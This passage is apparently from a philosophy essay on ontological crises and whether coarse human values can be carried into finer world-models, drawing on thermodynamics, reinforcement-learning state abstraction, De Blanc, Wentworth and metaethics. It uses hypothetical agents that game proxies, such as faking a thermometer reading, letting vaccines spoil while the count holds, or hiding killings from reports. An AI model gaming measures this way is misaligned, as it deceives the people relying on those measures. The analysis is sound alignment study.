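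Han (2026), in *Does the Universe Have Bugs?*, proposes that physicists search deliberately for exceptions, with AI's help. The same energy and materials can go into many different sequences, phase relations and feedback schemes, and Han thinks physicists have comparatively neglected these possibilities. The proposal is speculative, and there is no evidence for its most ambitious aim, control over local physical rules. But Han makes the useful point that failed searches support a limit more strongly than ordinary use does. Few everyday concepts have been tested this way.

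### What limits control of fine detail

The need to measure fine detail is one limit on what an agent can gain by acting on it. Recording whether each molecule in a litre of air is in the left or right half of the container takes 2.5 × 10²² bits, and erasing those bits at 300 kelvin takes at least 72 joules. That equals the most work an agent could get by using the record to gather the air into one half.

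Chaos is often a tighter limit. Suppose someone tried to reverse the motion of every molecule in a gas, as the radio pulse does with protons. Each collision multiplies an error in a molecule's direction by a hundred or more, so an error of one part in 10²⁰ would ruin the reversal after about ten collisions, or less than two billionths of a second in ordinary air. The protons in Hahn's experiment barely affect one another, so small errors stay small.

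These limits protect some coarse concepts much better than others. The laws of physics ensure that no arrangement of molecules gives a gas more energy than it received, and that no amount of control lets an agent run an engine forever on a single source of heat. Returning a spread-out gas to a corner by reversing the motion of its molecules is possible in principle, but it requires more precision than any foreseeable agent could achieve.

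Neither Landauer's bound nor chaos makes it difficult for De Blanc's temperature-keeping agent to hold a match under the thermometer. The exceptional state, in which the reading no longer matches the room, is easy to reach and lasts as long as the match burns. An agent with a finer model would know about the mismatch, while people who relied on the thermometer would see nothing wrong. Many of the indicators people use for health, wealth or safety seem more like the thermometer than the gas, since someone with modest resources can change the reading without changing what it is meant to measure.

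## Can a value stated in coarse terms be applied in a finer model?

*Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (Tegmark, 2014) raises the worry that a goal might turn out not to refer to anything real. This problem is more basic than a wrong measurement. A match held under a thermometer makes the reading wrong, but the room still has a temperature. In Tegmark's example, programmers tell an AI to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. The AI starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of people, discovers that there are no souls, and has no goal left to pursue. Tegmark thinks an instruction to maximise the meaningfulness of human life could fail in the same way.

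He concludes that the only goals sure to stay well defined as a machine gets more intelligent are goals stated purely in physical quantities, such as energy, entropy or the arrangement of particles. But nobody has found a goal of this kind that looks desirable. People are not the best solution to any well-defined physics problem, so a machine that pursued such a goal could probably achieve it more fully by getting rid of them.

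### Coarse goals as functions of microstates

Tegmark's claim about definability is too strong. Suppose *f* is a coarse-graining that assigns each microstate *x* to a macrostate, and *V* gives the value of each macrostate. Then

*U*(*x*) = *V*(*f*(*x*))

is a function of the physical arrangement and nothing else. "Keep at least 10 grams of ice in the glass" picks out a set of molecular arrangements just as a goal about energy does. If the things a goal concerns supervene on the microstates, a function like this always exists. Tegmark's own list of definable goals includes maximising the share of matter in the form of humans, and "human" is already a coarse concept. Entropy is on the list too, although its value depends on a choice of macrostates, as the mixing of neon isotopes showed.

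An agent still can't apply the goal until it knows what *f* is. Chemists could write down a good approximation of *f* for ice. Nobody can do this for a meaningful life, and for souls there is nothing to write down. Tegmark also points out that a complete measure of goodness would have to cover more than a googolplex of particle arrangements (a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros), most of them without stars, planets or people. But an agent doesn't need to evaluate every arrangement if it can recognise some clearly good ones and aim for those.

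Once *f* is known, a goal in the finer model can be both definable and desirable, because its appeal comes from the coarse goal people already had. But people may not value all the microstates in a macrostate equally.

### When a macrostate keeps its value

If an agent knows only that a system is in macrostate *m*, the value it should expect is an average over the microstates in *m*:

*V*(*m*) = Σ *P*(*x* | *m*, action) × *U*(*x*)

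Here *U*(*x*) is the value of microstate *x*, and *P*(*x* | *m*, action) is the probability of finding the system in *x*, given that it is in *m* and the agent has taken a particular action. *V*(*m*) is the same for every action if either of these conditions holds:

- *U* is constant within *m*, so it doesn't matter which microstate the system is in.
- No available action changes the mix of microstates within *m*.

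(With three or more microstates, a mix could also change in a way that happens to leave the average alone, but nobody could rely on that.)

The three-state system from earlier shows what happens when both conditions fail. In its first version, the chance of leaving macrostate M is 10% per step, whether the system is in microstate *a* or *b*. Let *U*(*a*) = 10 and *U*(*b*) = 0. If the system is equally likely to be in either microstate, M is worth 5. Suppose an agent then gains an action that puts the system into *b* whenever it stays in M. The value of M falls to 0, but every coarse forecast stays the same, including the 35% chance of staying in M for ten steps.

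The filter that let only red particles through acted on fine detail and made the coarse forecasts wrong. Here the coarse forecasts are right for both actions, so the coarse description has interventional closure as well as observational closure. Testing its predictions therefore could not reveal the loss of value.

Suppose a clinic records how many doses of vaccine it has in stock. A dose that has got warm no longer works, but it is counted like a good one until a nurse uses it. The count is a sound guide to the value of the stock while the refrigerator stays on. Someone told to maintain the count as cheaply as possible could switch the refrigerator off. The doses would spoil, but every forecast of the count would still be correct.

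The second condition explains why it rarely matters if people prefer some arrangements of gas molecules to others. Collisions scramble the molecules faster than anyone can steer them. Unlike the first condition, the second depends on what agents can do. The first condition also has a useful approximate form. If the values within *m* differ by at most some small amount, no action can change *V*(*m*) by more than that amount.

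### State abstraction in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from experience which actions earn the most reward. Researchers often simplify its task by merging states, a method called state abstraction, and have worked out when this is safe.

The strictest standard is *bisimulation*. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas 2026) defines it so that two states can share a group only if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group. The probability rule is lumpability applied to each action separately, and bisimulation adds the reward rule. If we treat *U* as the reward, *a* and *b* satisfy the probability rule but not the reward rule, so bisimulation would not allow M.

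Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman compared looser standards in 2006. Their hierarchy runs from bisimulation, the finest, to a standard that merges any states with the same best action, as *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes. Walsh, Li and Littman report in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* that an agent can safely plan with merged states if they share both the best action and its value. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a Markov chain with actions and rewards added.) If they share only the best action, the plan can be bad. Suppose an agent can go to *a*, worth 10, to *b*, worth 0, or to a third state worth 6. The same action is best in *a* and *b*, so the loosest standard merges them. If the agent values the merged state at 5, it will choose the third state and get 6, although it could have gone to *a* and got 10.

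The details an agent can ignore also depend on what it has to get right. Walsh and colleagues describe a small test world in which the agent has a position, a colour and a counter. The agent can track position alone if it only has to preserve the best action and its value, but it must also track colour to preserve the value of every action, because the penalty for one action depends on the colour.

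A coarse-graining can also preserve value when its forecasts fail. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) gives an example in which merging four states into two introduces no error in value, although the merged states don't form a Markov process themselves. So predictive success is neither necessary nor sufficient for a coarse-graining to preserve value.

Exact standards are of little use where no two situations are exactly alike, as Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out, so researchers also study groups of states that are nearly alike. Rosas proves a bound for such groups:

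error in value ≤ (learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − *γ*)

The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the simplified task. The abstraction error measures how much the states in a group differ in their rewards and where they lead. The discount factor *γ* sets how much future rewards count. When *γ* is 0.99, the bound is 100 times the sum of the two errors. Further practice reduces only the learning error, so a more capable agent that keeps the same coarse concepts may still be far from the true value. Rosas recommends starting with coarse groups and refining them once the learning error falls below the abstraction error.

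Some methods merge states according to how often the agent visits them, so the result depends on the agent's behaviour. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which an agent never visits part of a chain of positions, only ever observes a reward of zero, and so could merge the entire chain into one state. People's experience of a macrostate's value is limited in the same way, because it comes from whatever mix of microstates their actions and surroundings have produced.

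All of these results start from rewards already assigned to the fine states. After an ontological crisis, however, an agent has values for the old, coarse states and needs values for the new, fine ones.

### Fitting a map from the new model to the old

In the paper that introduced ontological crises, De Blanc proposed a procedure for applying a value stated in coarse terms in a finer model. It works for models with a finite number of hidden states.

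1. Write both models as tables. For each action, one table gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state.
2. Look for a map *φ* from the new states to the old ones, and a second map from old to new. The maps can be uncertain, so a new state might correspond to either of two old states with probability one half.
3. Measure how well the maps fit. Translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, and translate the result back. Compare this with the new model's own prediction. Do the same in the other direction, and for the sensor readings.
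4. Adjust both maps until the total mismatch stops falling.
5. Give each new state *y* the average value of the old states it corresponds to:

*U*new(*y*) = Σ *φ*(*x* | *y*) × *U*old(*x*)

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five locations. The best fit from ten runs matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and divided the new middle location about evenly between the two old middle ones. The right-hand end therefore kept its value of 1 and every other location got 0, as most people would expect.

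The result would be less obvious if the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four locations. The same map would then give the fourth of the five locations a value of 1 and the middle one 0.496. That second number comes entirely from the fit, since nothing in the goal as originally stated implied that the middle location was about half as good.

A translation is enough, even if the new model doesn't contain the old concept. No location in the five-part corridor is "the third of four", for example. But the procedure chooses a translation only by matching the two models' predictions. If swapping two old states would leave every transition and sensor reading the same, the procedure can't determine which new state corresponds to which old one, even if one old state is worth 10 and the other 0. And if a single old state turns out to be two new ones that behave alike, both will inherit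 its value.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. A map between a model with a million states and one with a billion would have 10¹⁵ entries. The search can also get stuck on a poor fit, and the method assumes that the agent's sensors and available actions stay the same.

### Finding the old concept inside the new model

Other proposals do need the finer model to contain the old concept. Arbital separates two difficulties in getting a machine to make diamonds. The programmers may not know what carbon ultimately consists of, and even if they do, they may not know how the machine's model represents it.

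One suggestion is to restrict the machine to hypotheses written in a rich language of objects, causes and categories. The hope is that the hypothesis that best explains the evidence will have a category for diamond, and that programmers will know how to search the list of categories for it. They could look for something made of units that each bond to four similar units, or for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, and repeat the search whenever the model changed. This approach fails if the best model has no such category.

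The machine could also ask its programmers when it is unsure, but it must still be able to recognise them. If it defines programmers as things made of carbon atoms and then finds that the world contains only quantum fields, it has the same problem.

A commenter on the Arbital page argues that the problem is largely an artefact of the example, because nobody would build a real system by writing "diamond" into a fixed model of physics. On the commenter's view, a machine would learn what a programmer is from its perceptions, and could relearn it the same way after its model of physics changed. This is a good reply to the original version of the problem, in which a hand-written definition fails, but it's less convincing for cases that the machine's perceptions never settled, such as whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts.

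The alignment researcher Abram Demski questions whether value has to be defined over microstates. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020), he describes a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a rational agent ranks complete physical configurations of the universe using a function that a computer could calculate. If the agent cares about beauty, the function must be able to detect beauty in a configuration of quarks.

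To show that there is an alternative, Demski sketches a framework developed by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which an agent assigns probabilities and values directly to propositions. "The garden is beautiful" can have a value even if the agent can't list the particle arrangements that would make it true. The framework doesn't require complete descriptions of the world to exist at all. It does require the values to be consistent with each other. If M divides into *a* and *b*, then

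*V*(M) = *P*(*a* | M) × *V*(*a*) + *P*(*b* | M) × *V*(*b*)

This is the same average as before, but the agent can start with *V*(M) instead of calculating it from the finer values. It can value M at 5 before it has heard of *a* and *b*, and keep that value after discovering them, provided their values average 5. With an even mix, those values could be 10 and 0, 5 and 5, or 0 and 10. Consistency with *V*(M) therefore doesn't determine the finer values, which the agent needs as soon as it can choose between *a* and *b*.

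This approach needs no translation into particles, but the agent's finer model must still contain the old proposition, so that learning about particles can change that proposition's probability. A review posted under the essay agrees that the problem of ontology is real but finds only a hint of a solution in Jeffrey and Bolker's framework. A full solution would have to specify the language of the propositions and explain how observations change their values. That criticism seems fair, although the framework shows that an agent can have coherent values without defining each one in terms of particles.

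### When there may be no good translation

Wentworth describes the general problem in *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020), a name he took from Demski. People mostly care about latent variables in their models of the world, which they infer from what they sense. Trees and a stranger's happiness are examples. People want the stranger to actually be happy, whatever they believe about it. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank these worlds. It might learn that people dislike news reports of mass killings, and then choose a world in which the killings go unreported.

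People's values are stated in terms of variables in their own models of the world. An AI that adopts a human model will make worse forecasts, but one that uses its own model may have no variable for what people value. Wentworth therefore asks which functions of the variables in the AI's model correspond to the variables in ours. He needs only a translation, and he expects one to exist for "tree", because trees are a repeating pattern that even an alien could notice, but not for "ghost".

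A reviewer of Wentworth's essay suggests building the translation in from the start, whereas De Blanc's agent has to find one after its model has changed. The reviewer's agent keeps one loosely specified model in human terms and considers only hypotheses that come with a map from their states to the states of that model. It can then work out the value of any state it learns about, but it can't consider a hypothesis without such a map. If the human model is too specific, the agent will be like the diamond-maker that could believe only in classical atoms.

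*The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021) uses depression as a more realistic example than ghosts. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition that causes symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. An AI might model all the symptoms and their connections without having a variable for depression, while the people it is helping can't follow that much detail but want depression cured. The AI shouldn't merely convince them that it has cured depression, and it shouldn't adopt their cruder model, because that would make it worse at helping. Demski doubts that a good translation between the two models always exists, and he would like an AI to recognise when there isn't one instead of using the best available.

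A weakness of fitted maps like de Blanc's is that there is always a best fit, even if it's a poor one, though a large remaining mismatch would be a warning. Yudkowsky considers such a case in Arbital's entry on rescuing the utility function. Suppose people had come to believe that caloric fluid made warmth good. After learning that there is no caloric, they could transfer their approval to the most similar thing in the new physics, which might be electricity. Yudkowsky thinks it makes more sense to go back to how they felt about warmth before the theory. He is less sure what to do when a moral theory didn't start from a factual mistake. His example is a believer in private property who learns that her body constantly exchanges atoms with the air. She could adapt her theory to atoms or rework it from the beginning.

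People face a similar choice in Demski's version of the ghost problem. They justify honesty and diligence by saying that these please the ghosts of their ancestors. When they learn that there are no ghosts, they could keep the values without the explanation, give up everything they had justified this way, or keep only some of the values. He thinks they would need philosophical help to decide and might not trust their own first reaction.

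For depression, Demski suggests relying on people's judgement about which models are better than their own. You might trust a distinguished psychiatrist to judge how depressed someone is more than you trust yourself, even if you can't follow the psychiatrist's theory. An AI could likewise pursue values using models that people believe track what they care about. This requires neither an exact translation nor a variable for depression in the AI's model. But people trust the psychiatrist partly because the theory led to better treatments, and patients can report whether they feel better. People would have no such record for an AI that distinguishes microstates nobody has ever told apart.

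## Do evaluative concepts do the kind of work that temperature does?

A gram of water at 80 °C melts almost exactly a gram of ice as it cools to 0 °C. We can predict this from the water's mass and temperature alone, and knowing what each molecule is doing would not improve the prediction. If cruelty, injustice and welfare supported predictions of similar quality, a machine with a finer model would have the same reason to keep those concepts as physicists had to keep temperature. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether moral concepts are useful in this way, though most of them did so to find out whether moral facts exist.

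### Does wrongness explain what people observe?

*Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin* (Cline 2015) retells Gilbert Harman's 1977 comparison of two observations. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and judges at once that a proton has gone by. Jane sees Albert pour petrol on a cat and set it alight for fun, and judges at once that he has done wrong. We need the proton to explain the physicist's observation, because it made the trail. We need the fire, the cat and Jane's moral outlook to explain hers, but adding that the act really was wrong seems to explain nothing more, since she would have made the same judgement either way.

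Harman thought a moral property could be the same thing as some descriptive property, in which case it would explain whatever the descriptive property explains. He did not conclude that morality is an illusion.

Nicholas Sturgeon denied that Jane would have made the same judgement whether or not Albert's act was wrong. If burning cats for fun is wrong, Albert could have avoided acting wrongly only by doing something else, such as pouring water on the cat to clean its fur. Jane would have seen that instead and would not have condemned it. Her judgement therefore depends on whether the act is wrong, so by Sturgeon's test the wrongness is relevant to explaining her judgement.

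Harman keeps the act the same and imagines that it isn't wrong, while Sturgeon keeps morality the same and imagines a different act. Harman's test is too strict, because temperature would fail it too. Nobody can change the temperature of a glass of water while keeping every molecule the same. But Sturgeon's test is too easy to pass. Suppose the rules of a foreign chess club happen to forbid setting fire to animals. With those rules kept the same, Albert could have complied only by doing something else, and Jane would then have judged him differently. So the club's rules pass the test, although Jane has never heard of them.

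It is fairer to judge evaluative concepts by the same test as any other coarse description. The test is how much better a forecaster can predict after learning that the concept applies, and how much of the finer detail the forecaster can then ignore.

### How well do moral explanations forecast?

Cline lists explanations that Sturgeon and his allies have offered, including that honesty creates trust, that racial oppression caused protest in apartheid South Africa, and that Mother Teresa's goodness won her a Nobel Prize. *Moral Explanations* adds the claim that the injustice of slavery contributed to its end. In *Moral facts and best explanations*, Leiter (2001) objects that nobody has shown that such facts would belong in the best explanation of the world. He also thinks that perceived honesty explains trust better than actual honesty does, because people trust those they perceive as honest.

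Suppose protests break out in 50% of societies where people believe they are treated unjustly and in 5% of the others, whether or not the society is actually unjust. Suppose also that people hold this belief in 80% of unjust societies and 20% of just ones. A forecaster who knows only that a society is unjust should estimate a 41% chance of protest, compared with 14% for a just one. But once the forecaster knows what people believe, learning whether the society is actually unjust doesn't change the forecast.

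Injustice may still explain events even if it causes them through people's beliefs. As David Brink pointed out, people in South Africa plausibly believed there was racial oppression because there was. But temperature is different, since ice melts at the same rate whatever anyone believes about the water.

Knowing that a society is unjust also does little to make finer detail irrelevant. We can ignore water's molecules once we know its temperature, but someone who knows that a society is unjust would still want to know about the harvest, the loyalty of the army and which groups are suffering. Slavery lasted for thousands of years in many societies, so its injustice alone would have been a poor guide to when it would end.

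Other critics say that the facts underlying a moral property cause everything the property is said to cause. Judith Thomson argued this about rudeness. Sturgeon replied that, by the same reasoning, beliefs and DNA would cause nothing, because they also consist of something finer. Teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare make a similar point with a pigeon that pecks at a crimson dot. The dot's crimson color was enough to cause the peck, but its redness is still relevant. If the pigeon pecks at every shade of red, "red" explains the peck better than "crimson" does.

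Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit call explanations of this kind "programme explanations". When boiling water in a sealed flask cracks the glass, particular molecules cause the crack, but the water's temperature ensures that some molecules will. Injustice might similarly ensure that some grievance or other sets off a revolt. Neil Sinclair accepts that moral explanations can work like this, but concludes that they can't settle the dispute between expressivists, who think moral statements express attitudes, and their opponents.

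Cline's own objection matters more to whether evaluative concepts survive. He grants that oppression causes protest and that kindness encourages friendship. Philosophers call words such as "kind", "cruel" and "oppressive" thick terms because they seem to both describe and evaluate, while thin terms such as "good" and "wrong" only evaluate. Following a book by Pekka Väyrynen, Cline assumes that the evaluation comes from attitudes speakers share and isn't part of a thick term's meaning. One piece of evidence is that someone can say "whether or not the show is lewd, it's not bad in any way" without contradicting themselves.

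If this is right, the predictive power of a thick concept comes entirely from its descriptive part. Cline imagines an opponent of genetically modified crops who says that a seed company's shares are falling because fewer farmers are planting such crops. The opponent is pleased, but a dismayed executive of the company could give the same explanation, and it would be just as good. A machine could likewise learn exactly what oppression leads to without any view on whether oppression is bad.

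Thin terms such as "good" express an evaluation but add little to a forecast. Mother Teresa's selfless charity explains her Nobel Prize better than her goodness alone does, because there are many ways of being good and most of them don't lead to prizes.

### Goodness as a cluster of properties

Richard Boyd and Peter Railton tried to say what goodness consists of, in a way that would let it have effects of its own.

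In *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), Boyd compared goodness to health and to biological species. No single feature makes an animal healthy, but a working heart, a steady temperature and a good appetite tend to occur together because each helps sustain the others. Boyd thought the things that satisfy important human needs, such as friendship, co-operation, control over one's own life and the enjoyment of art, cluster in the same way. Mutual respect, democratic institutions and education help sustain the cluster. On his account, goodness is this cluster plus the mechanisms that sustain it, and people can learn more about both by observation.

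The proposal gives "good" some predictive content. If friendship and control over one's life support each other, finding one in a community is evidence of the other. Boyd's argument depends on these links being fairly strong, and whether they are is a question for social science. The links could also break. A drug that made people content without friends would remove one of the mechanisms, and someone would then have to decide which parts of the old cluster mattered. We already face this choice with "happiness" when someone is satisfied with life but seldom feels cheerful, or the reverse.

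In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton began with the good of a single person. He imagined a traveller, Lonnie, who feels miserable and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it. Dehydration makes milk hard to digest, so clear liquids would be better for him. Railton defines a person's good as what a fully informed version of that person would want them to want in their actual situation. If Lonnie happens to drink clear liquids, he will feel better and may start to want them. The fact that they are good for him explains the change in his desires, even though he had no belief about it beforehand.

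Welfare is therefore more like temperature than injustice is. Injustice leads to protest through people's beliefs, but dehydration makes Lonnie ill whatever he or anyone else thinks. Many components of welfare, such as nutrition, sleep and freedom from pain, also have effects that don't depend on what anyone believes.

Railton proposed a moral standard that counts everyone's interests equally. A society that neglects one group's interests falls short of this standard, and the resulting discontent can force it to change. Railton compared such explanations to saying that a roof collapsed under snow because its rafters should have been eight inches deep instead of six. The deeper rafters would have been about three-quarters stronger, since bending strength rises with the square of a beam's depth. Here "should have been" means that the rafters fell short of a standard, and that shortfall explains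 the collapse.

The weak point is that the feedback depends on which groups can cause trouble. Farm animals, infants and future generations can't revolt, so a society could neglect all of them without the unrest that Railton describes. A forecaster would therefore do better with a variable for how much each group can disrupt society than with one for justice.

### Do cruel acts have anything in common?

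Cline's objection works only if a thick concept's description can be separated from its evaluation. John McDowell denied this in 1981. He accepted that two acts can't differ in cruelty without differing in some other way, but pointed out that cruel acts might still have nothing in common that a non-evaluative description could capture. An outsider with a long list of cruel acts, described without the word "cruel" or any similar term, might have no way of telling which new acts belonged on it. Simon Blackburn called this idea "shapelessness". Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that anyone who thinks thick concepts can't be broken down into description and evaluation has to accept shapelessness.

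In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen quotes two illustrations. In Margaret Little's, a person can be cruel by kicking a dog, teasing someone who is easily hurt or forgetting to send a party invitation, but a doctor who causes pain during a spinal tap is not cruel. In Simon Kirchin's, a child badly wants some chocolate. Refusing her might be cruel, or it might be kind if the chocolate could rot her teeth, but sharing it might still be kinder if someone has just hurt her feelings. Kirchin thinks such variations could go on indefinitely.

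Jackson, Pettit and Michael Smith replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They agree that extra facts can reverse a verdict. Breaking a promise looks wrong until we learn that it saved a life, and looks wrong again if many more people died as a result. But they think there is still a pattern, as Tsu explains in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2012). People learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, which would be a mystery if right acts had nothing in common at the descriptive level. What they have in common might be a disjunction. For example, every game might have at least one of the features F₁, F₂ and F₃, although no one feature belongs to every game.

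A disjunction that only lists the cases is trivial, since any collection of acts shares the property of being on its own list. Dennett's standard for a real pattern excludes such disjunctions because it requires a description of the data that is shorter than the full list. Given that standard, the argument from learning has some force. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to sort a thousand acts into cruel and not cruel. If people had picked one at random, a learner who had seen the verdicts on 50 acts could only guess at the other 950. Anyone who reliably does better must have found something much shorter than the list.

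Tsu reports Jay Garfield's objection that people could learn a pattern only if it were short and clear, so somebody should have been able to state it by now. This seems too strong. People recognise faces without being able to say how, and neural networks learn to recognise dogs in photographs from patterns that nobody has written down. In 2021 Liwei Jiang and colleagues trained a network called Delphi on about 1.7 million moral judgements, and people agreed with roughly 92% of its verdicts in tests. Users soon found failures on stranger questions, including a verdict in favour of committing genocide if it made everybody happy.

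Delphi differs somewhat from the outsider McDowell had in mind, because it learned from text full of words like "cruel" and "rude". Its success still shows that a finite system without a human's needs or upbringing can extend moral terms to many new cases, but it doesn't show where the pattern is. The shortest accurate description of cruelty might be a formula about acts and their effects, or it might be "whatever people brought up in this way would find cruel", in which case most of the information is in the people.

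Väyrynen thinks that shapelessness, even if it is real, has little to do with evaluation. Painful states may have nothing in common that someone could express without a concept like pain. Some anatomical structures keep their role in development when the underlying genes change, so a list of genes wouldn't pick them out either. Psychologists and biologists don't doubt their concepts for these reasons.

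Temperature shows what is right in this reply and what it leaves open. Most readers would see no pattern in a list of hot things described particle by particle, but the formula 1/*T* = d*S*/d*E* applies to them all without containing the word "hot". So microscopic variety is no objection to a concept if there is a regularity at some higher level.

Cruelty may have a rough regularity of this sort in psychological terms. As a first attempt, we might say that cruel people enjoy the suffering they cause or are indifferent to it. This covers the dog and the teasing, and it excludes the spinal tap if the doctor cares about the patient. It covers the forgotten invitation only if forgetting someone is a sign of indifference, which it often isn't. It also doesn't cover cruel laws, or parents who believe that beating a child is good for the child. The definition is useful for predicting how people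 will behave, but nobody has found a formula for cruelty comparable to d*S*/d*E* for temperature.

### Concepts whose boundaries depend on the valuer

If much of the pattern is in people, a different kind of mind might not find it. Yudkowsky said something close to this in a June 2024 comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, the post in which Wentworth guessed that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis.

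Yudkowsky's answer was less sweeping than Wentworth had expected. He thinks an AI's concepts are likely to match human ones to some extent where they serve only to predict the natural world, and he wouldn't be surprised if an AI had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects a worse match for concepts about what an agent can do, and the worst for "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand". An AI might have no notion of effort and instead sort problems by how well seven different kinds of method work on them, with no general category that corresponds to "easy". He considers human values heavily reflective, and thinks people tend not to notice this because they treat these concepts' boundaries as facts about the things they are judging.

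Others in the discussion tried to clarify the distinction. One gave "appealing" as a reflective concept, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as non-reflective ones. Another objected that marriage belongs with "appealing", since a Catholic priest and a civil judge can disagree about whether a couple was ever married. A third doubted that reflective concepts are special, because they can be restated as facts about the speaker. They thought a person could learn what an alien species values, or finds easy to understand, without any self-reflection.

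The third commenter seems right that people can learn a concept even when its boundary depends on the details of one species. Chocolate is toxic to dogs, and although what counts as "toxic to dogs" depends entirely on dogs' metabolism, people learn the concept and use it accurately. But they learned it by studying dogs. If human values are reflective in Yudkowsky's sense, a machine wouldn't find them without studying humans, though it could find electrons that way. This limits the argument from physics, whose best examples are variables that any observer of a gas would find useful.

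One commenter replied to Yudkowsky that a machine has to predict people too. The behaviour of anything that humans strongly influence, such as a city or a market, depends on what goes on inside humans, just as human values do. Treating people as if they pursue goals is an efficient way to predict what they do, so an accurate model of the world would probably contain those goals as fairly explicit variables.

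Wentworth replied more cautiously about a year and a half after the original exchange. He thought there was an argument that "easy for a human to understand" is a natural concept for any mind that models humans, though he wasn't confident of it. He also conceded that an AI would use such a concept very differently from a person. A person who finds a proof easy feels that it is easy and moves on, whereas an AI might use the concept only to predict which proofs people will accept. He concluded that human intuitions are a bad guide to how an AI will use reflective concepts, but that people might still be able to rely on the AI having them.

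In an earlier discussion, Wentworth assigned at least 85% probability to the view that the things humans care about, such as trees or other people, are natural abstractions. He was less sure that human values are, mainly because values can differ widely between distant cultures, whereas one would expect all observers of the world to arrive at the same natural abstractions. People can also share a concept but disagree about the value of what it describes, as when two farmers have the same concept of a wolf but disagree about whether there should be any wolves.

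He also suggested that a reflective description can pick out something that isn't reflective itself. His example was corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it. Yudkowsky had described it in terms of what an AI that knew it made mistakes would want from another AI it was building. That description is highly reflective, but the behaviour it picks out might have a simpler one. Some values could be like this. For example, "what I find refreshing" refers to the speaker, but much of what it covers is water, which can be described without mentioning the speaker.

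### Forecasting approval and judging outcomes

Suppose, then, that a machine's model does contain a variable for human values. There are two quite different things this could be:

- a forecast of what people call good, which is correct when it matches what they say
- a standard for judging outcomes, which is correct when it ranks better outcomes above worse ones, even if people currently disagree

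An accurate forecaster in 1700 would have predicted that most European merchants saw nothing wrong with the slave trade, but that forecast would have been a terrible standard for judging the trade. Forecasts and standards also respond differently to persuasion. An advertising campaign that makes people approve of a dangerous product raises the forecast of approval without making the product any safer.

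One of the commenters who expected machines to represent human values thought a good predictor would have something closer to a standard. Knowing the correct answers to a mathematics test helps in forecasting the mistakes students will make. Similarly, knowing what people would say about their values if they were more consistent and thought harder would help in forecasting what they say as they struggle to describe them. This is a good argument where people's thinking tends towards a particular result. But the dispute is about whether questions of value have correct answers regardless of what people say, as arithmetic questions do.

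Another participant noted that people often work towards goals very different from the ones they proclaim. A full model of a person might therefore contain one variable for the goals that fit their behaviour, another for their stated values and a third for what they would endorse after reflection. All three would help with forecasts, but forecasting success wouldn't show which to use as the standard.

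Even the first variable requires a choice of description. *The AI is the model* points out that a wish to go to the gym is not a wish for a particular arrangement of atoms. The wish exists only in a description that also contains the person, the gym and going there, and there is no single correct level for that description. A description at the wrong level could mistakenly list producing carbon dioxide among someone's goals, because their behaviour reliably produces it. *Training human models is an unsolved problem* concludes that a machine would have to model humans as humans model each other, which is a different task from modelling them in whatever way gives the best predictions.

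Carroll, who argues that undiscovered physics can't change everyday life, keeps physics and morality apart for a related reason. In *The Big Picture* (2016) he defends "poetic naturalism", the view that there is one world and many ways of talking about it, such as in terms of particles, fluids or people. On this view, a way of talking is good if it is accurate and useful within its range, so temperature and persons are as real as electrons. He thinks moral talk is different because its purpose isn't to describe what happens. People who agree on every fact can still disagree about what matters, so evidence may not settle their disagreement as it could settle one about the age of the universe. Carroll concludes that people construct their moral systems, starting from what they already care about.

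Boyd and Railton have a good answer to part of this. Heat is molecular motion, though nobody could have deduced that from the meaning of the word "hot". Similarly, goodness may be nothing over and above natural facts, even though no one can deduce "good" from a physical description. Jackson and Pettit suggest how the identification might go. Temperature is whatever plays temperature's role, and goodness might be whatever plays the role that people give it in their shared moral thinking, once they have corrected that thinking in the light of evidence and argument. Disagreement among people who know all the facts would then show only that some of them haven't finished correcting their moral thinking.

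Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons challenged this answer in the early 1990s by imagining a planet, Moral Twin Earth. Its inhabitants use "good" much as we do, to praise, to advise and to settle what to do. But their psychology is slightly different, and a different cluster of properties guides their use of the word. Most people feel that we and they could still disagree about what is good. If "good" worked like "water" or "temperature", we couldn't, because we would simply be talking about different things. A realist can insist that this feeling is mistaken, or that both peoples would converge if they reasoned for long enough, but neither reply is supported by evidence like that from thermometers and engines. A machine that studied both planets could describe both clusters perfectly and forecast what each would lead to, but it would still need a further reason to judge outcomes by one cluster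 rather than the other.

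## When should finer facts change an evaluation?

Someone can apply a concept correctly and still learn something that makes them doubt its importance. A patient whose heart is beating but who will never regain consciousness is still alive. But when relatives who have always valued life learn from the doctors what being alive consists of in this case, they may wonder whether this is what they valued. Philosophers have argued about when such facts should change what people value, most thoroughly in debates about personal identity (what makes someone the same person over time).

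### Parfit's argument from below

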